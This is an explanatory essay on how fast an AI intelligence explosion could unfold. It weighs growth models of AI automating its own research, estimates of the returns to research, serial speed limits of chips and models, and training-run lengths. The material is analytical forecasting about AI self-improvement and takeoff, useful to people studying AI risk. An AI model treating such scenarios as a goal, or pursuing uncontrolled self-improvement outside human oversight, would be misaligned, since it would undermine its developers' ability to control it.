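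One objection is that natural selection may have favoured better brains more strongly once early humans competed mainly through intelligence, which could have hidden diminishing returns. Yudkowsky accepts that selection probably intensified, but argues that this can explain only so much. A mutation that makes its carriers 3% fitter has only about a 6% chance of spreading through a whole population, and takes some 875 generations to spread through half a million individuals. Mutations with much smaller benefits nearly always disappear, so evolution would have stalled if each improvement to the brain had brought only a tiny advantage.

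This is reasonable evidence that better brain designs kept bringing benefits up to the human level. It is not evidence of a takeoff in weeks, because evolution needed millions of years. Yudkowsky expects engineers to find the same improvements far more easily than natural selection did, since they can plan ahead, but fossils can't show how much easier it would be.

Other critics accept that the jump to humans was enormous but think it was a one-time gain from acquiring language, which let people share and accumulate knowledge. On this view, most of the human advantage comes from large numbers of people building on one another's discoveries, and a somewhat better brain would add little. Yudkowsky finds it easy to believe that humans crossed an important threshold but much harder to believe that it was the last one, because people still cannot expand their brains onto new hardware or rewrite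 their own mental code.

More specifically, the critic who proposed the rule about doublings argued that chimpanzees already had superb vision, movement and social understanding, but almost no ability to use symbols. Adding that one missing ability brought a huge gain, although the brain only about tripled in size. Computers have been good with symbols from the start, and people have worked on every promising approach to AI, so the critic saw no comparable gap for a sudden advance to fill. Engineers can also copy one another's inventions, whereas other apes could not copy human genes, so a lead in AI should be harder to keep.

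That explanation gives a useful condition for a sudden jump, but the critic was too confident that AI fails to meet it, because a system can be very strong in most respects and still lack something important. Ord says that an AI that could do ordinary professional computer work perfectly might still lack creativity, continual learning, or the ability to learn from few examples. If one of these is what AI lacks, it could be in much the same position as the chimpanzee.

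The philosopher David Chalmers argued that greater intelligence brings at least a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent machines, and cited Alan Turing as an example from the history of computing. In Chalmers's view, Turing's abilities differed only modestly from an average person's, but Turing designed a computer, while the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the very beginning of the field, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that returns would stay high through many rounds of improvement.

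The same reply applies to people who use chips or chess to rule out a takeoff. Ord shows that returns measured over a limited range can't prove or rule out an explosion unless we already know the form of the growth equation, because unusually high returns later can make up for low ones now. He still counts high returns as some evidence for an explosion and low returns as some evidence against one, but he would also want to know whether returns are rising or falling and how much each cycle of the feedback loop can be shortened.

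## Are the returns to research high enough for self-sustaining growth?

If AI does the research that improves AI, each improvement speeds up the search for the next one. But researchers use up the easiest improvements first, so the search gets harder. Economists usually weigh these two effects with Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation, and most recent work on AI takeoff uses some version of it.

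### The standard model

Let *A* be algorithmic efficiency and *L* the number of researchers. In the model, efficiency improves at the rate

dA/dt = δ L<sup>λ</sup> A<sup>1 − β</sup>

where δ, λ and β are constants. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the proportional growth rate, which is easier to interpret:

growth rate = δ L<sup>λ</sup> / A<sup>β</sup>

The constant λ measures how much extra researchers speed up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some researchers duplicate each other's work. The constant β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same researchers make progress half as fast once efficiency has quadrupled. With a fixed number of human researchers, progress would therefore slow over time, as the record of research productivity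 suggests.

Now suppose AI takes over all of the research on a fixed stock of chips, *C*. When AI becomes twice as efficient to run, the same chips can run twice as many copies, so the number of researchers is proportional to efficiency: L = C × A, in suitable units. Putting this into the equation gives

growth rate = δ C<sup>λ</sup> A<sup>λ − β</sup>

Each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of researchers, which multiplies the growth rate by 2<sup>λ</sup>, and makes ideas harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2<sup>β</sup>. Most writers compare λ and β using the ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort. If r is above 1, growth speeds up, and each doubling takes less time than the one before. If r is 1, growth is exponential, and if r is below 1, the growth rate gradually falls toward zero.

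In Jones's model, the effort needed for each doubling rises by a factor of 2<sup>1/r</sup>, so an r of 1 is the same threshold as in Solomonoff's and Bostrom's models. The 14% rise in effort per doubling for chips corresponds to an r of about 5, and the sixfold rise for US economic productivity corresponds to an r of about 0.4. The r for AI algorithms could be anywhere between the two.

Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses r for the whole exponent of A, 1 + λ − β, rather than for the ratio λ/β. Both versions of r pass 1 at the same point, but they usually differ elsewhere. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, for example, the ratio is 2 and the exponent is 1.5.

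Some gains reduce the compute needed to train AI instead of the compute needed to run it, so the same chips produce a better system rather than more copies. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) fit these gains into the same equation by assuming that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency, an assumption they call potentially questionable.

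### How much r matters for speed

An r above 1 does not by itself produce a takeoff in weeks. Suppose the first doubling after AI takes over lasts three months. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, r is 1.2 and each doubling takes 7% less time than the last. Ten doublings, or a thousandfold gain, then take about 22 months. If λ is 1 instead, r is 2 and ten doublings take about 10 months.

The second case does speed up greatly near the end. Its tenth doubling takes four days, and all later doublings would fit into the following ten days if nothing stopped them. As with Yudkowsky's halving series, the takeoff would last only weeks if measured from a late enough starting point.

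The speed also depends on λ and β separately, not only on their ratio. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, r is again 2, but ten doublings take 14 months instead of 10.

Growth slows only gradually as r falls below 1, the threshold for self-sustaining growth. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.75, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes 11% longer than the one before. If growth starts fast enough, ten doublings, or about a thousandfold gain, still take only about 50 months.

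The starting speed matters more than r for a very short takeoff. For ten doublings to fit into a week, the first would have to take about two days if r is 2 (with λ at 1), or less than a day if r is 1.2.

### Estimates of r

AI has never done all of the research on a fixed stock of chips, so estimates of r come from years when people did most of the research and had more chips every year. When the number of researchers grows at a steady rate, efficiency in the model eventually grows at r times that rate, so r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of researchers. If efficiency triples each year while the number of researchers doubles, r is ln 3 / ln 2, or about 1.6.

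*Estimating idea production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) gave an early estimate below the threshold. Tadepalli gives its figure for computer chess as 0.83, with a range of 0.53 to 1.12.

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) used evidence from several areas of machine learning and computer science, and measured research effort by the number of human researchers. They found that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing, which would put r above 1. Tadepalli reports their range as 1 to 4. Davidson and Houlden (2025) later used a central figure of 1.2 from computer vision, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

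Chan and colleagues rely mainly on Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), which gives central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for the returns to research in three areas of AI. Two of the three 90% intervals, however, include values below 1, and the widest runs from 0.38 to 2.71. Chan and colleagues conclude that diminishing returns would probably not prevent an intelligence explosion, but acknowledge that the data are limited.

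The last column of the table shows how long ten doublings would take under each central estimate if the first doubling took three months and λ were 0.6. Eth and Davidson give no central estimate, so the column shows the times for their whole range.

| Estimate | Evidence | Central r | Range | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 45 months |
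| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | n/a | 1–4 | 11–30 months |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 22 months |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 21 months |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 14 months |
| Tadepalli | Mostly the cost of running AI | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 27 months |

The central estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, but none implies a takeoff of weeks with a three-month doubling. Even an r of 4 gives a takeoff of 11 months. The estimates are also not fully independent, because the field is small and Davidson and Ho each worked on two of the studies in the table.

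Several problems could bias these estimates. I think the most serious is that computing power grew quickly throughout the period. Anyone who credits researchers with gains that depended on this growth, such as most of the Transformer's, will overestimate r for a takeoff on fixed chips.

Other problems push the estimate of r up or down. Most studies miss part of the progress because they leave out post-training and better tools for AI agents. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in each field. If helpful ideas came from neighbouring fields that were growing faster, research effort grew faster than the count, and the true r is lower than their estimate. If the neighbouring fields were growing more slowly, the true r is higher.

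Estimates of algorithmic progress in language models give a rough idea of the uncertainty in r. OpenAI's staff has grown about 2.3-fold a year. If research effort has grown at the same rate, Anson Ho's best guess that efficiency rises tenfold a year implies an r of about 2.7. The 57% a year that Patel and Han measured in small models implies about 0.5, and the 9% a year that remains after removing gains from scale implies about 0.1. An r of 2.7 would produce rapid acceleration, while 0.1 would produce almost none. Which estimate is right depends on how much past progress would have happened without more chips, and these records are not enough to determine that.

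### How much more research does a better AI do?

The simple model starts after AI has taken over all of the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* adds a way to check how strong the feedback is before then. It multiplies three quantities:

1. how much efficiency rises when research effort rises;
2. how much AI capability rises when efficiency rises;
3. how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable.

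If the product is above 1, AI progress can speed up without any growth in human labour or computing power, which the paper calls a self-sustaining acceleration.

The paper assumes that efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which makes the return to research exactly 1. It measures AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Past training runs suggest that each doubling of effective compute adds about 4.5 points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points would have to double research effort, or raise it by roughly 15% per point.

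Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research about 15% more productive. Nobody has measured this directly, so the paper makes a rough estimate by comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 and scored 16 points lower. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold labour uplift, meaning that AI helped them as much as working four times faster would have. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point.

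On that calculation, the loop was a little over half as strong as self-sustaining growth requires. The fourfold figure is very likely too high, according to the paper, so the real shortfall was probably larger. But the paper also gives a reason to think the gain per point is probably rising, which is that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The effect of the latest few points could therefore be much stronger than the average over all 16.

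Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, who worked on the paper, called the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. They could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Five to ten times too weak, or nearly strong enough?

The science fiction writer and futurist Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, concludes that the feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Chan and colleagues agree that it is still too weak, but think newer AI systems are probably bringing it close to the threshold. Both cite *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, so they disagree mostly about which numbers to put into the model and how quickly those numbers are changing.

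Labour uplift is the most important input. In a METR survey in early 2026, technical workers reported uplifts of 1.4 to 2 times, much lower than Anthropic's fourfold figure. Spread over the same 16 points, a twofold uplift is only 4% per point.

The answer also depends on how much labour contributes to research. AI research also needs computing power for experiments, so researchers who work four times faster do not produce four times as much progress. If companies divide their budgets sensibly, labour's share of spending indicates how much it contributes. One estimate puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of developing a model. On that basis, a fourfold increase in labour would raise total research effort by only about 60%.

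The following table shows how many times stronger the loop would have to be to reach the threshold, calculated from these inputs with the paper's formula.

| Labour uplift over 16 points | If research effort rises as much as labour | If labour is a third of research effort |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.8 times | 5 times |
| 2 | 3.6 times | 11 times |
| 1.4 | 7 times | 22 times |

If labour counts as a third of research effort, uplifts of two to four give almost exactly Naam's range. Naam may have reached it differently, but the table shows that a shortfall of five to ten times does not require unusual assumptions. The paper gets its own 9% by treating the whole labour uplift as an increase in research effort, although it warns that the true increase is smaller.

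Higher returns to research would strengthen the optimists' case. If the returns were 1.89, Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models, instead of 1, the threshold would fall from 15% per point to about 8%, and Anthropic's fourfold figure would already meet it. This calculation uses one of the highest estimates for each input, so it is weak evidence that the loop has crossed the threshold, but it does show that the data rule out little.

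Naam also distrusts the benchmarks that suggest rapid automation. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts of the length of tasks that AI can complete with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times those in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's. The gap at OpenAI widened between June and October.

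Chan and colleagues put more weight on the trend in automation. Anthropic told them that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. If each new model automates a larger part of the work than the last, a shortfall measured over the past two years will soon be out of date.

We can test this with the paper's threshold. The capabilities index has been rising by about 14 points a year, so at 15% per point, AI would have to multiply total research effort about eightfold each year. A company that had truly reached a fourfold gain would need to pass thirtyfold a year later. A rise that large should be easy to notice, so I would give more weight to whether it happens than to any current estimate of r.

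### More copies and better copies

In the standard model, a better AI is equivalent to a larger number of worse ones. Tadepalli objects that this implies a large enough crowd of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Tadepalli's model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work it does per unit of computing power. Both have to improve quickly enough for growth to sustain itself. If only efficiency improves, companies get enormous amounts of AI labour for some tasks, but people still have to do the rest, which slows research down. Improving only capability lets AI do more kinds of work, but the same chips have to be shared among them.

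The first problem, a version of Brooks's argument about programming tools, is that automating 90% of the work could make research at most ten times faster. Tadepalli assumes that extra work on some tasks can partly make up for a shortage on others. With the value Tadepalli uses for this substitution, the limit at 90% automation is more than 350-fold if computing power is unlimited. The result does not depend on the substitution assumption, which looks optimistic. Under Brooks's stricter rule, the return on capability at Tadepalli's central values would fall from 3.45 to about 1.35, still above 1.

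Tadepalli estimates capability using METR's time horizon, the length of task (in skilled human time) that an AI completes half of the time. In the paper's data, the time horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of this growth to software, and estimates from the lengths of METR's tasks that each doubling automates about 60% of the work people still do. On these figures, better software alone would shrink the human share of research by about two-thirds each year.

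If the length of tasks AI can complete is growing more slowly inside companies than on benchmarks, as Naam argues, Tadepalli's estimate of the return on capability is too high. A constant gap between benchmarks and real work would not affect the estimate, which uses only the growth rate of the time horizon.

Efficiency is closer to the threshold. Tadepalli estimates that it grows by 0.92 a year on a logarithmic scale, or about 2.5-fold, while research labour grows by 0.86 on the same scale. The return to research is therefore 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. Doubling cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the twofold gain that self-sustaining growth requires.

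Tadepalli then drew random values for all the inputs 200,000 times. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of the draws, and the return for efficiency was the lower of the two in 80%. The 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the ranges reflect disagreements between published estimates, some from different periods. The draws are more useful for deciding what to measure, since none of those in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

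The model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, which could make an explosion less likely. It also leaves out full automation and AI that chooses research directions better than any person, either of which could make an explosion more likely.

### Help from other industries

The acceleration can continue even if software improvements alone are not enough to sustain it. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in one industry helps research in others, and higher output pays for more research. In this model, growth becomes explosive if these effects together overcome diminishing returns.

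Suppose the number of automated researchers depends on software efficiency multiplied by computing power, and those researchers improve both. Software and hardware then each contribute to growth in the number of researchers, so growth speeds up if their r values sum to more than 1. Software progress with an r of 0.8 would slow down by itself, but it would accelerate if hardware had an r above 0.2.

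This makes eventual acceleration more likely but barely raises the chance of a takeoff in weeks, because new chips take too long to reach data centres. In the simulation by Davidson and colleagues, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to a singularity, where growth becomes infinite, within six years. They also find that a singularity can occur even while AI cannot do some tasks, if automation advances quickly enough.

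### From years to weeks

Chan and colleagues calculate how quickly progress could accelerate on fixed chips. They average Ho and Whitfill's results, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, and assume that the first doubling of efficiency takes 4.5 months. Each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress is ten times as fast as at the start. If the equation still held, all later doublings would take about seven weeks in total.

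The λ of 1.40 is suspiciously high, since it implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, when duplicated work should make the gain less than twofold. Lowering λ to 1 with the same r lengthens the 17 months to 23. The starting speed makes a bigger difference. If efficiency doubled every 18 months at first, as in the experiments on small models, the same acceleration would take nearly six years.

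Eth and Davidson expect that AI able to fully automate its own development could produce dramatically more advanced systems within months. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden gave about a 60% chance that such AI would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. Compressing ten years into one requires an average speed-up of about tenfold, whereas a takeoff in a week needs several hundredfold.

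The same model allows a much shorter takeoff if the number of researchers jumps at the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens (small pieces of text) a day. In one set of tests, AI systems used about half a million tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. If expert-level AI needs no more computing power to run than today's systems, OpenAI could at that rate run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands that the leading companies employ.

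Suppose full automation multiplied the number of researchers by 1,000. With λ at 0.6, progress would be 63 times as fast, and a doubling that previously took 4.5 months would take about two days. If r were 1.2, ten doublings would then take 16 days. The standard model can therefore produce a takeoff in weeks with ordinary returns to research, because most of the acceleration comes from the sudden increase in the number of researchers.

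There are good reasons to doubt that result. Automation has been gradual so far, and if AI takes over the work task by task, much of the speed-up will come before full automation. The equation is also least reliable for changes of this size. Economists have tested it against growth of a few percent a year. It implies that an unlimited number of researchers could make unlimited progress instantly, even though some problems have to be solved in order. It also leaves out any limit on experiments, and Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, could not settle whether more research labour can make up for a shortage of computing power.

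The equation also treats every improvement as taking effect as soon as a researcher finds it. But frontier training runs can take three months or more, and Ord shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth can become infinite at a finite date only if the time between AI generations shrinks rapidly towards zero.

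## How much faster would each round of research have to run?

In Jones's model, enough researchers can make any discovery almost instantly, but real research happens in rounds. Someone has an idea, tests it, waits for the result and uses it to choose the next test. A takeoff in weeks would have to fit many rounds into those weeks, and adding researchers does not necessarily shorten each round.

Serial speed is how fast one chain of dependent steps runs. Suppose a project needs seven experiments in a row, each takes a day, and each result shows which of ten possible experiments to run next. One researcher needs a week, and so do a million researchers if they wait for each result. They could instead finish in one day by running all 1.1 million possible experiments at once. Adding an eighth step would then require ten times as many experiments to finish in a day, while researchers who waited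 for each result but worked 14% faster could fit it into the same week.

Most accounts of automated research emphasise the number of AI researchers that could work at once. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson, who worked on several of the growth models, suggests that only "double digits" of people might be behind today's biggest AI innovations. A company with an AI of similar ability could run thousands or millions of copies. Those copies could test many unrelated ideas at once, but when one idea depended on the result of another, they would still have to wait for that result.

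### Fast transistors and slow neurons

Yudkowsky's case for a very fast takeoff relies on serial speed. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while the clock that times a processor's basic steps ticks billions of times a second. People can recognise a face in a fraction of a second, so the brain must do it in roughly a hundred sequential steps or fewer. It compensates for its slowness by using nearly 100 billion neurons at once. If the same computation ran on parts a million times faster, thought would speed up by the same factor.

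This is good evidence that human thought is nowhere near a physical speed limit. But a processor has far fewer parts working at once than a brain, so it would have to use much of its extra speed to do the work of many neurons one after another.

Clock speeds also stopped growing quickly about twenty years ago. Intel's first microprocessor ran at 0.74 megahertz in 1971, and its fastest Pentium 4 reached 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, a doubling about every 2.7 years. Until then, smaller transistors had needed less voltage, which let engineers speed up the clock without overheating the chip. Once the voltage stopped falling, they could no longer do this. Intel's fastest desktop chip of 2024 reached 6.2 gigahertz in short bursts, only 63% more than the Pentium 4. At that rate, clock speed would take 28 years to double. The chips that run today's AI models have slower clocks, at about two gigahertz.

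Designers have made chips do more in each clock cycle, so ordinary programs have sped up more than the clock has. But most of the growth in capacity has come from doing more operations at once. The fastest supercomputer of 2006 ran at 0.7 gigahertz, and each core of the current leader, LineShine, is about 75 times as fast as one of that machine's cores. A faster clock alone could explain this only if LineShine ran at more than 50 gigahertz, which no commercial processor comes close to.

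One argument for a fast takeoff is that each doubling of computing power makes researchers think twice as fast, which halves the time to the next doubling. The argument is weaker if a doubling instead provides twice as many researchers working at the old speed, because each round of research then takes as long as before.

### How fast current models write

A language model usually writes one token at a time, each depending on those before it, so its writing speed is a fairly direct measure of serial speed. *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, from the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, lists a speed of 103 tokens a second for Anthropic's leading public model at maximum effort. A token is about three-quarters of an English word, so this is roughly 4,600 words a minute. People speak at about 150 words a minute, read at about 240 and type at about 40.

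Faster versions are available at a higher price. The previous model wrote 62 tokens a second, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1*. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that a "Fast mode" can run the new model up to 2.5 times faster for twice the price per token. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) describes a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that runs on Cerebras chips and writes up to 750 tokens a second, as much as 14 times the standard speed. The fastest model in Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price* in July 2026 was Mercury 2, at 939 tokens a second, though it was not among the most capable.

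| Model | Tokens per second | Words per minute | Compared with human speech | Compared with human reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62 | 2,800 | 19 times | 12 times |
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum effort | 103 | 4,600 | 31 times | 19 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | Up to 750 | 34,000 | 225 times | 140 times |
| Mercury 2 | 939 | 42,000 | 280 times | 176 times |

Speed of thought is harder to compare, because people do much of their thinking without words. Fable 5.2 spends about 232 seconds on a question before answering, long enough to write 18,000 words of reasoning. A person would need two hours to say that many words aloud. But an expert might see the answer at once, and the model may write out many steps that a person would skip. Speech is therefore only a rough standard, and the comparison can't support an estimate much more precise than "tens to hundreds of times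 faster".

That is far below a factor of a million. At two gigahertz, a chip's clock ticks about 19 million times for every token that Fable 5.2 writes. Much of this time goes to fetching the model's parameters from memory and passing the results through its layers in order. That leaves plenty of room for faster designs, but transistor speed is little help in predicting how quickly anyone will find them.

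A model that writes faster doesn't always finish its work sooner, either. Fable 5.2 took an average of 44 minutes per task on Artificial Analysis's tests, longer than nearly all of the 73 models compared. It wrote 275 million tokens over the full set of tests, against 110 million listed for Fable 5.1. If the two models ran at comparable settings, Fable 5.2 spent about 50% longer writing, despite its higher speed. Similarly, chip designers used faster computers to design more complicated chips in the same amount of time.

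With a fixed stock of chips, running copies faster also means running fewer of them. If the Fast mode's price is double because its text costs twice as much to produce, the same chips would produce half as much text in total. Each copy would write 2.5 times as fast, so the company could run only a fifth as many copies.

### When part of the work doesn't speed up

Brooks's argument about programming tools is a case of Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who was concerned with how far parallel processors could speed up a program. If a share *u* of the work takes as long as before and the rest runs *s* times faster, then:

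speed-up = 1 / (u + (1 − u) / s)

Suppose thought takes 90% of a research cycle and waiting takes the other 10%. If thought becomes 1,000 times faster and the waiting stays the same, the cycle becomes 9.9 times faster. Even instantaneous thought would only make it ten times faster.

| Share of the cycle that stays the same | Thought 30 times faster | Thought 1,000 times faster | Thought a million times faster |
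|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 10% | 7.7 times | 9.9 times | 10 times |
| 1% | 23 times | 91 times | 100 times |
| 0.1% | 29 times | 500 times | 999 times |

If each doubling takes one research cycle, doubling every week instead of every 18 months requires the cycle to run 78 times faster. However fast the thinking becomes, this is possible only if the waiting that can't be sped up takes less than 1.3% of the original cycle, which is less than a week in 18 months. A thousandfold gain in a week requires about ten doublings, so the cycle must run 780 times faster, and the waiting must take less than about 17 hours.

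Many fields are far from this. A researcher who responded to Yudkowsky's argument online recalled an experiment that took about three months to design and build and then almost a year of collecting data around the clock. If designing and building it had taken no time, the project would have finished only about 1.25 times as fast.

But the unchanged share is not fixed, because researchers can use extra thought to reduce waiting. Eth and Davidson suggest that many AI researchers could find bugs before an experiment starts, choose experiments that reveal more, and stop each one as soon as the result is clear. If this halved the waiting in the 90–10 example, the limit would rise from ten times to twenty. Reaching 78 times would require cutting the waiting almost eightfold.

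### What takes calendar time in AI research

Small experiments are the quickest part. OpenAI says its researchers commonly start a batch of experiments in the evening and review the results the next morning. At that pace, ten experiments that each depend on the previous result take ten days. OpenAI says Ultrafast mode is speeding this up to several rounds in a working day. This is weak evidence of a general speed-up because it comes from a product announcement. Writing text faster would also help little with an experiment that mostly involves training a model.

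Most of the computing power OpenAI used in 2024 went to experiments, according to press reports cited in Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*.

The longest single wait is usually pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) puts the length of a leading training run at about three months. The steps of pretraining must run in order, because each adjustment to the model's parameters starts from the result of the previous one. Developers can use more chips to process more text in each step, but beyond a certain point this brings little benefit.

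Reinforcement learning usually comes after pretraining. The model attempts tasks, and training reinforces whatever led to success. Eth and Davidson describe this kind of later training as much shorter than pretraining but increasingly important. It also has a serial limit, because the model must finish an attempt before anyone can score it. If each attempt took 44 minutes, as Fable 5.2's test tasks do on average, 1,000 rounds in a row would take a month. A model that worked 14 times as fast would need just over two days. Developers can also start new attempts before training on the old ones is finished, though a slightly outdated model then makes the new attempts.

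Evaluation is easier to split up. One copy of Fable 5.2 would need 31 days to write the 275 million tokens for Artificial Analysis's tests, but the tasks don't depend on one another, so many copies can do them at the same time and finish in little more time than the slowest task takes. Tests of how people use a model, or of whether it behaves well over several weeks, are harder to shorten.

Companies can overlap all these stages, so the gap between releases is a poor measure of generation time, the time from one AI system's work to a successor that can use the result. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November. A company with enough chips could start a three-month training run every week and eventually release a new model every week. But each model would still take three months to train, so an idea from one model could not improve a newly trained one for at least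 three months.

### Can training runs become shorter?

Epoch AI estimates that the training time of leading language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and expects it to reach an economic limit of about nine months around 2027. Epoch AI's other analysis puts the limit at one year.

The limit exists because a developer who starts later can use better chips and algorithms. Suppose a model must be ready by a fixed date, and the effective compute that a day of training provides grows at a continuous yearly rate *g*. A run of length *L* has to start *L* years before the deadline, with the chips and algorithms of that time, so its effective compute is proportional to:

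L × e<sup>−gL</sup>

This is largest when *L* = 1/*g*. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold, which makes *g* about 1.4. The best length is then 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, which matches Epoch AI's central estimate.

The same formula suggests that faster progress would make runs shorter. If *g* were ten times as large, the best length would be about 26 days, because a model that took longer would be out of date before it was finished. Eth and Davidson make this point too. Developers choose how long to train a model, and during a takeoff they would have strong reasons to choose shorter runs.

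Eth and Davidson also explain how developers could shorten training runs without giving up better models. If researchers improved training efficiency 30-fold, developers could use a factor of three to shorten a two-month run and the remaining factor of ten to train a more capable model. Repeating this would bring training time close to zero. They conclude that retraining would probably delay a software intelligence explosion rather than prevent it, though they call the question open.

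After four such rounds, training runs would have shortened from two months to about 18 hours, and the four earlier runs would have taken 89 days in total. But efficiency would have risen by 30<sup>4</sup>, or 810,000-fold. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated a gain of about 22,000-fold for the whole period from 2014 to 2023, and much of that may have depended on larger amounts of compute. Shorter training runs are therefore plausible during a takeoff that is already producing enormous gains, but they can't explain how those gains begin.

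Forethought's note considers how much retraining would slow the acceleration. It starts from a rough estimate that the efficiency of AI software has to double five times before the pace of research doubles. For the whole cycle to run twice as fast, training must also become twice as fast, which requires one more doubling of efficiency. Six doublings are then needed instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. In an extreme case where one doubling would have been enough, retraining raises the number to two, so the delay matters most in the scenarios that would otherwise be fastest.

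This calculation assumes that training runs have been getting shorter as progress sped up. Forethought also modelled a more sudden case, in which AI takes over research while a training run still takes 100 days. In its main example, software in the model reached infinity in about five months without retraining and 16 months with it. Starting with 30-day runs shortened the 16 months to ten. Even with very favourable assumptions and 30-day runs, software took 3.2 months to reach infinity, more than twice as long as without retraining.

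Forethought considers these results rough, and they assume developers can split training across enough chips to turn efficiency gains into shorter runs. If developers can't, the delays would be longer. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* predicts a slower takeoff than Davidson does, partly on the general grounds that "everything is always harder and always takes longer than you think", but gives no estimate of its own.

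The models also leave out improvements that don't need a new training run, such as better instructions for the AI or better software around it. A takeoff within weeks would have to rely on these improvements, or on training runs that had already become very short.

### What happens if rounds cannot shrink to nothing?

Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* compares recursive self-improvement to the howl of a microphone placed near its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel back to the microphone, so the volume rises in steps. People barely notice steps that short, and an equation for smooth growth describes them well enough. Such an equation is less suitable for AI research, where a step can last months.

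Let *T<sub>n</sub>* be the length of round *n* and *A<sub>n</sub>* the AI's capability after it. Ord proves that capability grows to infinity by a fixed date only if two conditions both hold:

1. T<sub>1</sub> + T<sub>2</sub> + T<sub>3</sub> + ... adds up to a finite time;
2. A<sub>n</sub> eventually passes every limit as the rounds continue.

The first condition lets infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period. The second prevents the gains from shrinking so quickly that capability levels off. Larger gains in each round cannot make up for rounds that shorten too slowly, because any finite period would then contain only a finite number of rounds, each with a finite gain.

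Rounds of research can keep getting shorter while their total time still grows without limit, as happens if they take 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. If they take 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, the total is finite, at 1.64 times the length of the first round. The roboticist Hans Moravec found the same difference in a model where researchers run on the machines they improve. In his model, machine speed becomes infinite in a finite time if it rises with the square of the number of generations, but not if it rises only in proportion to that number.

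Solomonoff's series, in which each round takes half as long as the last, meets the first condition only as long as the halving continues. The table starts with a 24-month round and assumes that each round doubles capability, then adds a minimum round length of one month.

| Round | Length without a minimum (months) | Total | Length with a one-month minimum (months) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
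| 1 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 2 | 12 | 36 | 12 | 36 |
| 3 | 6 | 42 | 6 | 42 |
| 4 | 3 | 45 | 3 | 45 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 46.5 | 1.5 | 46.5 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 47.3 | 1 | 47.5 |
| 7 | 0.38 | 47.6 | 1 | 48.5 |
| 8 | 0.19 | 47.8 | 1 | 49.5 |
| 9 | 0.09 | 47.9 | 1 | 50.5 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 48.0 | 1 | 51.5 |
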